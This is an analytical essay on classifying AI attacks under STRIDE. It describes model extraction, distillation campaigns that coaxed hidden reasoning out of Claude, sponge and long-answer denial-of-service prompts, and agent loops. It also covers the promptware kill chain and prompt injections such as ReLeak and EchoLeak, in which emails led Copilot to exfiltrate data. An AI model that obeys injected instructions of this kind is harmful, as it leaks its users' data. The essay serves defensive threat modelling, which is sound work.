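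The books were already on sale, so the harm is mainly to copyright. But the same method could expose a confidential document if the model had memorized it. That would probably be harder, since a famous novel appears online in many copies and quotations while a private document might appear once. The attacker would also need to know or guess how the document begins.

Memorization also affects how serious the theft of a weights file is. A German court ruled in a case against OpenAI that text encoded in a model can itself be an infringing copy, though the ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. Whatever the courts decide about copyright, memorized private text is another reason a team should treat its model's weights file as confidential.

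### Copying a small model exactly

With a simple model, an attacker can calculate the weights from a few answers. A logistic model with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, returns a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*))

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the bias *b* are secret. Rearranging the formula gives:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

The attacker can calculate the left side, called the log-odds, from the answer. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and three suitable queries are enough to find three unknowns.

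| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Answer | Log-odds | Rounded answer | Log-odds after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | 0.1 | −2.20 |

At (0, 0) the log-odds equal the bias *b*, which is −1. The second answer gives *w*₁ + *b* = 0, so *w*₁ is 1. The third gives *w*₂ + *b* = −2, so *w*₂ is −1, and the attacker now has the whole model.

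If the service rounds its answers to one decimal place, the same calculation gives a bias of about −0.85 and weights of 0.85 and −1.35. At (2.3, 1), for example, the real model returns 57% but a copy with these values returns 44%, so the two give different decisions if the cutoff is 50%. The attacker can improve the copy by sending more queries and fitting the weights to all the answers.

Removing the probabilities doesn't stop the attack either. Suppose the service answers "yes" when the probability is above 50% and "no" otherwise. By varying *x*₁, the attacker can find that the answer changes at *x*₁ = 1 when *x*₂ is 0, and at *x*₁ = 2 when *x*₂ is 1. The line through those two points separates "yes" from "no" everywhere, so the attacker can copy every decision, though not the probabilities.

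Tramèr and colleagues carried out attacks like these on commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a logistic model with *d* features takes *d* + 1 queries if the attacker can choose the features freely. Copying a larger model on Amazon's service, one that recognized handwritten digits, took 650 queries and cost 7 cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They used only the public interfaces and did not try to bypass authentication or access control, so stricter permissions on the weights would not have stopped them.

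Marshall and colleagues recommend returning rounded confidence values. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on logistic models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still worked much better than using labels alone. For two-class linear models, a method that used only labels needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations did.

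Small neural networks were harder to copy from labels. It took 108,200 queries on average to make a copy that agreed with the original about 98% to 99% of the time. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, these queries would cost about $11, so query limits would slow such an attacker more than the price would.

Recovering a model's weights through queries is a clear case of information disclosure if the owner keeps the weights secret, because the attacker gets the same numbers that a stolen file would contain. It can also disclose training data, since some kinds of models include training records among their parameters.

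### Copying commercial language models

A large language model has too many weights to recover this way, but a competitor can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but many forbid outsiders from distilling them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies in February of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven companies and gave figures for five:

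| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These accusations come from a competitor, although Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory in September 2026, including five of the seven Anthropic named. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

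Many of the campaigns targeted the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. Providers often hide these steps or show only a summary. Alibaba allegedly made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

Claude's interface returned a reference to the hidden reasoning, which the service could use to look up that reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

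OpenAI found a similar campaign against its own models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), the operators got the protected reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or compromising a database.

Access control can help against only part of this, because someone who buys transcripts doesn't need an account with Anthropic. The fake accounts and stolen credentials in Anthropic's report are ordinary spoofing, and identity checks make them harder to use. But Anthropic says that SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that logged their users' conversations.

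The campaigns also disclosed customers' information to Anthropic. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Some requests contained internal code and working passwords. This is direct information disclosure, and it could have harmed Moonshot's customers even if nobody had trained a model on Claude's answers.

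### Defences against distillation

A single request may look harmless, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts targeting one ability. It also summarizes Claude's reasoning and has stopped new accounts from editing the messages that come before that reasoning. Early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's new methods cut the amount of harvested data by around 90% to 99%.

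In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei (2026) summarizes these figures from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

Hiding a model's exact reasoning may not be enough to prevent copying. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers usually test these defences straight after distillation, while a real attacker would keep training the copy. They trained their copies further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Copies first trained on data easily obtained from current interfaces then improved as much as copies first trained on the full hidden reasoning.

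OpenAI found instead that exact reasoning produced better copies than summaries did, even after some reinforcement learning. O'Shei describes that training as lightweight, so the difference might be due to the amount of extra training or to the tasks, which in OpenAI's case were coding and defensive security. A provider would be unwise to rely only on hiding the reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that protecting answers as a batch could work better than protecting each one separately.

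### Does copying behaviour disclose anything?

Extracting hidden reasoning fits STRIDE's definition of information disclosure well, because the attacker obtains particular text that the provider decided to withhold. Solving for a model's weights fits for the same reason.

Training on ordinary answers is harder to classify. The student model has its own weights, which may not resemble the teacher's, and the competitor has seen only text it was allowed to see. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that such copying often violates the developer's terms of use. Violating those terms is a breach of contract, but it doesn't make the answers confidential.

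The best counterargument is that the teacher's overall behavior is valuable and confidential, even if no single answer is. Microsoft accepts something like this, because its definition of model theft includes a functionally equivalent copy made only from the model's responses. The argument is strong for a classifier with few possible inputs, but less convincing for a language model, because a copy may match it on coding tasks and differ on almost everything else.

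A team can reasonably record the threat of someone copying a model through queries under information disclosure so that it doesn't get lost, but it shouldn't expect the usual controls, such as encrypting the weights, to work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the copy's abilities depend partly on how many answers the attacker collects and how much computing power they have to train the copy. The provider can therefore reduce the damage by catching the attacker early, whereas someone who steals the weights file gets the full model at once.

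### Is a system prompt a secret?

Operators often tell a language model not to reveal its system prompt, but users often get it to reveal the prompt anyway. Microsoft no longer treats this as a vulnerability. It still treats extracting another user's input as one, even though the model may receive the system prompt and that input as text in the same way.

Microsoft's position makes sense for a prompt that only sets the assistant's tone and tasks. It also discourages operators from relying on secrecy that they probably can't maintain. But disclosing a prompt could do harm if it contains a password, a customer's details or an unannounced product name. The safest approach is to assume that any user can read the system prompt and to keep such information out of it. If a password is already there, the team should replace it and store the new one where the model can't read it, because stronger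 instructions not to reveal it won't reliably protect it.

This advice doesn't cover secrets that the model needs to do its job, such as the emails an assistant has to summarize. An outsider who uses an injected instruction to make the assistant send those emails elsewhere has still caused information disclosure in the ordinary sense.

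## Which attacks on a model are denial of service?

An attack on a model is clearly denial of service if it uses up computing power that other people's requests need. Most attacks that run up the victim's bill also fit the category, although the service may keep working. The disputed attacks are those that make a model's answers useless without slowing it down.

### Why inference is easy to exhaust

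*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model processes the whole prompt in one pass, then writes the answer one token at a time, with another full pass for every token. It also keeps intermediate results in memory until the answer is finished. The computing resources a request uses therefore rise roughly in line with the length of the answer, and a provider can't tell from a short prompt how long the answer will be.

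Suppose a service can produce 5,000 tokens a second. It can answer ten requests a second if each answer takes 500 tokens, but only one every four seconds if each answer takes 20,000.

A limit on the number of requests does not account for how many tokens each request uses. Suppose each account may send ten requests a minute. Ten ordinary requests use 5,000 of the 300,000 tokens that the service can produce in that minute, which is less than 2%. Ten long ones use 200,000, or two-thirds. Two accounts sending long requests could therefore exceed the service's capacity while staying within the limit.

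### Inputs that waste energy or time

An image model can also use more energy and time on one image than on another of the same size. Many of the values the model calculates along the way are zero, and some hardware saves work by skipping them. According to *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024), an attacker can craft an image that produces fewer zeros and so cancels the saving. Researchers call such inputs sponge examples. An attacker who has the model can calculate one directly, while an attacker without it can start from random images and repeatedly breed new ones from those that use the most energy or time.

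According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), the original sponge examples increased the energy use and response time of language models by a factor of about 30. In one test, a single input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. A much shorter delay could matter in a car, which may hit a pedestrian it identifies correctly but too late. Li and colleagues cite attacks that slow camera and laser-based perception using changes too small to notice.

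*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) moved the attack to training. An attacker who controls a few of the updates to a model can make it use more energy on every later input. The attacker tampers with the model to cause a denial of service, and here the tampering matters more for the defence. Limiting each user's requests would do little, because even ordinary requests now use more energy. The operator would have to repair the model, which Cinà and colleagues found may cost too much for most users.

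### Very long answers

Li and colleagues searched for short prompts that make a language model give the longest possible answers. Their program, which needed no access to the model's internals, repeatedly adjusted a 20-token prompt using only the length of the answer as feedback. It cost about two cents to find a prompt that made DeepSeek R1 write 4,096 tokens, the most the test allowed.

They then attacked their own servers. Five to ten of these prompts a minute cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal and made responses up to 100 times slower. One small server with four graphics processors ran out of memory after about 80 prompts, and many requests failed. A large provider has far more hardware, so a single account would do much less damage there. The prompts also rarely worked on other models, except those fine-tuned on the same data.

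The defences they tested all had drawbacks:

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cap answers at 1,024 tokens | Almost none | Cuts off long answers |
| Cap answers at 128 tokens | Stopped the slowdown | Too short for many uses |
| Stop answers that repeat themselves | Only delayed the collapse | Lowers throughput for everyone |
| Pause each request after a set number of tokens so that others get a turn | Kept the service running against one attacker | Slows long legitimate answers; several attackers can still fill the queue |

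An attacker can make someone else's request use much more compute. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid puzzles in documents that a model would read while answering another user's question. On one set of factual questions, the puzzles increased the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 from about 160 tokens to 7,440, a 46-fold increase, and o1 still answered every question correctly. In another test, GPT-5's reasoning went from 560 tokens to about 15,500.

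The puzzles didn't have to be hard by human standards. Three models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a puzzle with many small steps works best because the model can check each step and backtrack if it finds a mistake. Better models may still be vulnerable. In an updated version of the paper, Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

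Three tools for detecting malicious prompts missed the puzzles. Rewriting the documents before the model read them kept reasoning to at most 1.5 times the normal amount, but reduced accuracy from 60% to 40% or 50%.

### Agents that don't stop

A provider can cap the length of one answer, but an agent may call its model many times during a task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a malicious tool server that exploits this. When an agent calls the tool, the server reports progress and requests another call containing a long list of numbers. After several rounds, it returns the correct result.

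In the most extreme case, the average output per task rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, or 658 times as much. Energy use rose by a factor of about 100 to 560. Other work on the same machine ran at roughly half its usual speed, so this was denial of service in the ordinary sense, even though the agents usually completed their own tasks. Monitors for unsafe behavior flagged less than 3% of the attacks, presumably because nothing in the conversation looked harmful.

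An agent can also get stuck when every part of the system reports accurately. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer of a business software service who can add a tool to the provider's agent. The tool accurately reports whether the staff directory has finished synchronizing. The customer asks the agent to create a channel and to confirm, before it stops, that synchronization is complete. But other updates keep arriving, so the directory is never fully synchronized and the agent keeps checking. In one test, this raised the number of tool calls from 5 to the limit of 200.

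STRIDE per element could easily miss this attack, because the tool returns an accurate status and finishes promptly each time, and the request sounds reasonable. To catch it, a team would have to ask what condition makes the agent stop and whether an outsider can prevent it. These questions seem worth asking about any agent. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 36 resource-exhaustion flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

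### Running up the bill

In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker cheaply triggers work that the victim has to pay for. Zhang and colleagues studied a form that exploits an agent's memory. Many agents send all their earlier tool results back to the model with each new call, and the provider charges for them every time. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T*, the total input over *N* calls is:

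*NP* + *N*(*N* − 1)*T* / 2

With *P* and *T* both at 1,000, ten calls use 55,000 input tokens and twenty use 210,000, almost four times as many. An attacker who controls a tool can therefore greatly increase the bill by padding the tool's results and prompting the agent to continue. In tests at list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary one.

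STRIDE defines denial of service as denying or degrading service to users, which doesn't quite describe an attack that runs up the victim's bill. If the victim has no spending limit, users may notice nothing while the bill grows. If there is a limit, the attack can use it up and stop the service. Denial of service is still the best of the six categories for this attack because the same controls apply, but the team should set separate limits for each user and task so that a single attacker can't use up a shared budget.

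Zhang and colleagues combined limits on prompt size, prompt growth, repeated calls and total spending. Together, the limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed. Deleting old tool results would also save money, but agents then completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on them. When the software summarized the results instead, agents completed 10 or 11 of the 12, depending on the provider.

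Few developers seem to use such limits. In a random sample of 95 public code repositories for tool servers and their connections, only 17 had any of the four kinds, and just one limited cost. Limits also don't identify an attack. Zhou and colleagues found that, on most models, their malicious server still worked under tight limits and used as much as the limits allowed.

### When the service answers but is useless

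Some attacks make a model refuse reasonable requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* describes attacks on safeguards, the filters that check requests for harmful content. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains one version, in which an attacker adds text to a template that a user's software inserts into every prompt. The safeguard then misclassifies the user's harmless requests as dangerous and blocks them. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) tests a similar attack on systems that look up documents before answering. The attacker plants a document that makes the model say it doesn't know. The attack counts as successful if the system answered the question before the document was planted but not afterwards.

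These attacks can reasonably be called denial of service. NIST defines an availability attack as one that disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to a service, and it counts some data poisoning as such an attack. A search tool that always answers "I don't know" is as useless to a lawyer as one that is offline. Indiscriminate poisoning can likewise deny service by making a model too inaccurate to use.

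The main objection to this reasoning is that it sets no obvious threshold. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 94% doesn't make a model unavailable, but it's hard to say how large a fall would. NIST separates availability attacks from integrity attacks partly by the attacker's aim, since an integrity attack produces outputs that suit the attacker. But some attacks fit both descriptions. If a company plants a document so that a chatbot won't discuss its product recall, customers lose access to an answer and the company gets the output it wanted.

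A more useful test may be whether users can tell that the service has failed. A user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, as they would during an outage, so refusals provoked by an attacker fit denial of service fairly well. Even if a model is wrong so often that it is worthless, its plausible wrong answers are better treated as a loss of integrity, because users may act on them.

False alarms are harder to classify. Suppose a security team can check 200 alerts a day, and its detector normally raises 100, of which five are real attacks. An attacker then triggers 3,900 false alerts. The team can now check only 5% of them, so if it picks alerts at random, it will find about one real attack every four days. Each false alert is a wrong answer, but the harm comes from using up the analysts' time. Denial of service therefore seems the better label, although the detector hasn't slowed down.

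The choice of label matters because rate limits and budgets, the usual controls for denial of service, work for only some of these attacks:

| Attack | Rate limits and budgets | Robustness and data checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that cause very long answers | Useful if they count tokens as well as requests | Checking accuracy won't reveal the attack |
| Agent loops and denial of wallet | Limit the damage | Inspecting tool results may catch some padding |
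| Sponge poisoning | Little use, since every request costs more | Control who can change the model; measure its energy use before release |
| Planted document that causes refusals | Little use, since one document may be enough | Control who can add documents; regularly repeat questions with known answers |
| Altered prompt template | Little use | Inspect the template; test the safeguard on harmless requests |
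| Poisoning that lowers accuracy | Little use | Check the training data; keep an earlier model to go back to |
| Flood of false alarms | Useful if the team can group or limit alerts by source | Make the detector harder to trigger |

The team also has to monitor different things for each attack. Response times would look normal while a planted document was blocking answers, and accuracy could look normal while hidden puzzles were multiplying the computation needed for every request.

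## Are jailbreaks and prompt injection elevation of privilege?

Prompt injection is elevation of privilege when it makes a model use access that the attacker doesn't have. A jailbreak usually isn't, because the attacker gets forbidden text but no new permission. Some researchers classify jailbreaks as privilege escalation (another name for elevation of privilege), but they define privilege differently from STRIDE.

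### Whose rules the attacker breaks

A jailbreak violates the model provider's rules, while prompt injection violates the instructions of the user or of the operator, the business that built a product on the model.

| | Jailbreak | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Usually the user | The user | Someone who writes content that the model reads |
| Rules broken | The provider's safety rules | The operator's instructions | The user's or operator's instructions |
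| Who is attacked | The provider, and anyone the answer helps to harm | The operator | Usually the user |
| Possible effect | A chatbot explains how to make a weapon | A shop's chatbot issues a refund that nobody is owed | An assistant forwards the user's mail to a stranger |

The same text can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. A hostile email might bypass an assistant's safety training and then make it send threats to the user's colleagues. But many injections need no jailbreak, because they trigger routine actions, such as forwarding emails or opening files, that the assistant would not normally refuse.

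Definitions of prompt injection vary. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, treats jailbreaking as one form of it in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. A team that follows OWASP can't give a single answer on whether prompt injection is elevation of privilege, because the term then covers both a user trying to make the model tell rude jokes and a stranger trying to get the user's files.

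A privilege is something that the owner of a system or its data permits a party to do. This may differ from what the party is able to do. For example, an employee who guesses a colleague's password can read the colleague's mail but has no permission to read it. For a language model, a threat analysis must also distinguish between what the model can do, what its training makes it refuse to do, and what the person giving the instruction is permitted to ask for.

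### The promptware kill chain

Security teams often describe an attack as a kill chain, a series of stages at any of which a defender might stop it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, apply this idea to "promptware", their name for prompts that work like malware. Their chain has seven stages:

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access (prompt injection) | The attacker's instructions enter the text that the model reads | Instructions in the title of a calendar invitation |
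| Privilege escalation (jailbreaking) | The attacker gets the model past a rule that would have stopped it | Role-play that makes an email assistant obey a stranger |
| Reconnaissance | The attacker's prompt makes the model find out which data and tools it can reach | Looking for files or a command line |
| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | A false entry in ChatGPT's long-term memory |
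| Command and control | The model fetches new instructions from the attacker | ChatGPT repeatedly checking a GitHub page for commands |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other programs, users or devices | An email assistant copying the instructions into outgoing mail |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted | Stolen data or money, or the attacker's code running on the victim's computer |

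An attack can skip stages or combine them. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and counted at least 21 that went through four or more stages.

A shorter article with the same title, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, February 2026), describes one of these attacks. Researchers put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google Assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and secretly streamed video of the victim.

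Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has no user accounts or administrator access in the usual sense. They define privilege as the model's willingness to use abilities that its training or system prompt restricts. They therefore regard a refusal as a privilege boundary and a jailbreak as a way to cross it.

A provider uses safety training to restrict what users can get from a model. For example, the provider knows that the model can write malware, decides that users shouldn't get it, and relies on refusals to enforce that decision. Refusals are unreliable, but so are some permission checks. When someone exploits a bug in an operating system's permission check, security engineers still call it elevation of privilege.

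The case for calling a jailbreak elevation of privilege is strongest when the refusal depends on who is asking. Suppose a provider answers certain questions for verified virologists and refuses them for everybody else. A member of the public who gets those answers through a jailbreak has gained access that the provider grants only to other people, which is elevation of privilege in the ordinary sense. If the attacker did it by pretending to be a virologist, it is also spoofing. If the provider refuses everyone, no user has greater privileges that the attacker could gain.

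The kill chain is less convincing as an account of attacks on assistants. Brodt and colleagues say that injection alone may be enough if the model would carry out the request anyway. Three of their 36 entries have no privilege escalation. The methods listed for the rest vary widely and include two role-play jailbreaks, many cases of "instruction override" or "control bypass", and a way around the approval step in Cursor, a coding assistant. Getting past an approval step that software enforces is clearly elevation of privilege, but it is much less clear that the term covers persuading a chatbot to swear, which Brodt and colleagues give as an example of a withheld ability.

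The order of the kill chain's stages is also a problem. Schneier and colleagues write that a model processes an instruction hidden in a document "with the same authority as a system command". If that's right, the attacker's text has the operator's authority before any jailbreak takes place. In STRIDE's terms, the elevation of privilege often happens at the stage the kill chain calls initial access.

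*STRIDE-AI*, the 2026 framework, lists only "alignment bypass" under elevation of privilege. A team relying on this entry might test thoroughly whether its model refuses harmful requests but never check what the model's tools can access.

### Refusals as behaviour

The opposing view is that a refusal isn't a permission check. A permission check decides whether a given identity may perform a requested action, however the request is worded. A refusal is part of a model's output, so the same user may get a refusal for one wording and an answer for another. On this view, a jailbreak makes a model misbehave but doesn't give anybody a permission, because the refusal never enforced one.

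On the same view, prompt injection is a confusion of data with instructions. Shostack describes it as input confused with code and lists it separately in PHANTOM-B instead of under a STRIDE category. Brodt and colleagues compare prompt injection with attacks on databases, scripts and operating system commands, and say all four have a similar root cause, which is that the system doesn't separate instructions from data.

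A defence against prompt injection would have to separate instructions from data, as defences against SQL injection do, but nobody has a reliable way to do this for language models. Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable". He regards it as a failure of controls, particularly of attempts to compensate for the missing separation by having the model reason about whether its input is safe.

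Shostack compares an injection to "popping calc", the custom of proving that an attack works by opening the calculator on the target's computer. The calculator is harmless, but the attacker could have opened another program. His website contains a comment with an instruction for any language model that summarizes the page to praise his training courses. The praise would do little damage, but an assistant that followed this instruction might also follow one to send the reader's files.

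The comparison is good, but it also weakens the case that these attacks are not elevation of privilege. Someone who opens a calculator on another person's computer has run a program without permission, which is elevation of privilege. So an attack can be caused by a confusion of data with instructions and still result in elevation of privilege. The same is true of SQL injection, which has its own name but can give an outsider control of a database.

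Brodt and colleagues think comparing prompt injection to SQL injection understates the danger. A SQL attack typically affects a database, while an injected prompt can use any tool or permission the application has. This is a strong reason to ask what the model has access to, whether or not the attack is called elevation of privilege.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes an older version of this problem. A company had a compiler that let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the company kept its billing records in the same directory.

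A user told a compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using authority that they don't have themselves.

Elevation of privilege fits prompt injection when the assistant has access that the attacker lacks and the injected text makes the assistant use that access for the attacker. It doesn't fit an ordinary jailbreak, in which the model writes something objectionable but uses no access on the attacker's behalf. It also doesn't fit a user who gets an assistant to delete the user's own files, since the user could already delete them.

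Hardy's remedy was for the user to give the compiler both a file's name and the right to write to that file. The compiler would then have used the user's own rights to write the user's output, and couldn't have overwritten the billing records. An operator can similarly run each of an assistant's tools with the rights of the person making the request. A customer who asked a support chatbot to look up someone else's order would then get nothing, however they worded the request.

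This remedy doesn't stop a hostile email, because the assistant is already using the user's rights, and the user may search their own mailbox. The software would have to detect that the email prompted the search and limit the search to what the sender may see, which is presumably nothing. That's difficult when the model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, because nothing in the resulting search identifies the sentence that caused it. The problem was easier in Hardy's compiler, where the file name that came from the user could be identified.

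### Four cases

A useful test for elevation of privilege is whether the attacker gained an unauthorized ability, such as searching a mailbox, or only received a particular piece of information. If the test covered every unauthorized action, it would include almost every attack, even reading a secret.

| Case | What the attacker may do | What the attacker can do after the attack | Elevation of privilege? |
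|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot shows forbidden text only to the attacker | Ask questions and read the answers | Read an answer that the provider wanted to withhold | No, unless the provider grants such answers to some users only |
| A user steers an assistant's tools beyond the user's own rights | Use the assistant for their own account | Use the assistant's wider access | Yes |
| A hostile email acts with the reader's access | Send the reader an email | Search the reader's files and receive the results | Yes, followed by information disclosure |
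| An injection reaches another customer's data | Use their own part of a shared service | Read or change another customer's records | Yes if the attacker can direct the access; otherwise information disclosure |

A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot produce forbidden text isn't elevation of privilege. The attacker already had permission to use the chatbot, and the answer gives them no access to anyone's account or data. The text may still be dangerous, but STRIDE's categories don't measure how harmful an answer is. In 2023, Microsoft likewise considered a manipulated answer out of scope if only the attacker saw it, and rated it more severe if other users saw it or it affected decisions about them.

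A chatbot may also claim to have given an attacker a privilege when it hasn't. In *STRIDE-AI*'s test, a chatbot replied that it had made an email's sender an administrator. That would be a serious elevation of privilege if the chatbot had used a tool to change the account, but without such a tool the reply is only text. A tester therefore needs to check the account as well as the conversation.

**Steering an assistant's tools.** OWASP gives the example of an attacker who gets a customer support chatbot to search private data and send emails. The chatbot has permission to do both but the attacker doesn't, so the chatbot is a confused deputy. The expense claim with the note about Grandma is similar. The employee may submit a claim but not approve one, and the note gets the claim approved.

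OWASP's recommended controls include giving the model the least access it needs, keeping credentials in ordinary code where the model can't use them freely, and requiring a person to approve risky actions. These are conventional defences against elevation of privilege, so a team that classifies the threat this way can find them directly. They work even if the model follows the attacker's instructions, which makes them more dependable than a system prompt that tells the model to be careful.

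**A hostile email.** Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reported three attacks of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails, chats and files. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), they worked like this:

1. The attacker sent an email, which the target didn't have to open.
2. The target later asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the email while answering.
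3. Instructions in the email made Copilot send private data to the attacker's server, through the address of an image, a link to a saved file, or code.

Microsoft fixed the three flaws between September and November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attacks that used them.

The sender, who had permission to put a message in an inbox, could now get data out of a company's files. Neither the target nor Copilot gained any access. Copilot was entitled to read everything it read, so a team that asked only whether Copilot had exceeded its permissions would have missed the sender's new access.

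Brodt and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison's rule that data theft of this kind requires an assistant to read untrusted input, have access to sensitive data, and be able to send information out, so removing any one of these conditions prevents it. For an email assistant, the third is probably the easiest to restrict, because its job is mostly to read email from strangers and remember what is in the mailbox. But AIAIAI.FYI notes that Copilot's documented block on outbound traffic from its sandbox failed in this case.

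Some hostile emails don't elevate privilege. If an email makes the assistant describe it as urgent, the sender gains no access to files or tools. The effect is closer to tampering, because the reader gets a misleading summary.

Suppose two companies use the same assistant, and a user at one of them gets it to open the other's sales records. The attack works because the assistant has too much access. The operator should first fix that by using ordinary software to limit each session to one company's records, so that no prompt can reach the other's. Further training might make the model refuse more often, but a new wording could still succeed.

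If the assistant only repeats something another customer typed, classifying this as information disclosure is enough. The attacker has received private information but can't choose what to open or change.

### Microsoft's advisories

The third answer is that the effect decides the category. The same injected sentence may be harmless in a chatbot without tools but disastrous in an assistant that can read a company's files, so giving both cases the same label makes little sense. Microsoft's triage likewise rates prompt injection by what the attacker achieves. OWASP says the impact depends largely on the business context and on how much the model can do by itself.

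Microsoft's advisories show how the principle works in practice. Each has a CVE number and usually names a cause and an impact. One of the best known is for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot from June 2025 that let an attacker steal data by sending an email. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces Microsoft's description of the cause as "Ai command injection". The advisory's title describes the flaw as an information disclosure vulnerability, according to the vulnerability database GCVE.

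The table lists 15 advisories from 2025 and 2026 and is not exhaustive. It uses Microsoft's files and database records from INCIBE, GCVE, MITRE (*CVE-2026-21520*) and OpenCVE (*M365 Copilot Spoofing Vulnerability*, 2025). It also uses pages from the security company STAR Labs, including *CVE-2026-26136* (2026), and a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*).

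| Advisory | Date | Product | Cause as described | Impact category | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | June 2025 | 365 Copilot | AI command injection | Information disclosure | INCIBE, GCVE |
| CVE-2025-53773 | August 2025 | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio | Prompt injection | Remote code execution | GCVE, Brodt and colleagues |
| CVE-2025-53774 | August 2025 | 365 Copilot BizChat | Command injection | Information disclosure | INCIBE |
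| CVE-2025-53787 | August 2025 | 365 Copilot BizChat | Command injection | Information disclosure | INCIBE |
| CVE-2025-59252 | October 2025 | 365 Copilot | Command injection | Spoofing, later information disclosure | OpenCVE, GCVE |
| CVE-2025-59272 | October 2025 | 365 Copilot Business Chat | Command injection | Information disclosure in the title, spoofing in the impact field | GCVE |
| CVE-2025-59286 | October 2025 | 365 Copilot Chat | Command injection | Spoofing, later information disclosure | OpenCVE, INCIBE |
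| CVE-2026-21520 | January 2026 | Copilot Studio | Command injection | Information disclosure | MITRE |
| CVE-2026-26133 | March 2026 | 365 Copilot | AI command injection | Information disclosure | GCVE |
| CVE-2026-26136 | March 2026 | Copilot | Command injection | Information disclosure | STAR Labs |
| CVE-2026-26129 | May 2026 | 365 Copilot Business Chat | Improper handling of special elements | Information disclosure | Microsoft |
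| CVE-2026-42824 (SearchLeak) | June 2026 | 365 Copilot | Prompt injection through a link | Information disclosure | ThaiCERT |
| CVE-2026-42895 | June 2026 | 365 Copilot | Command injection | Tampering | Microsoft |
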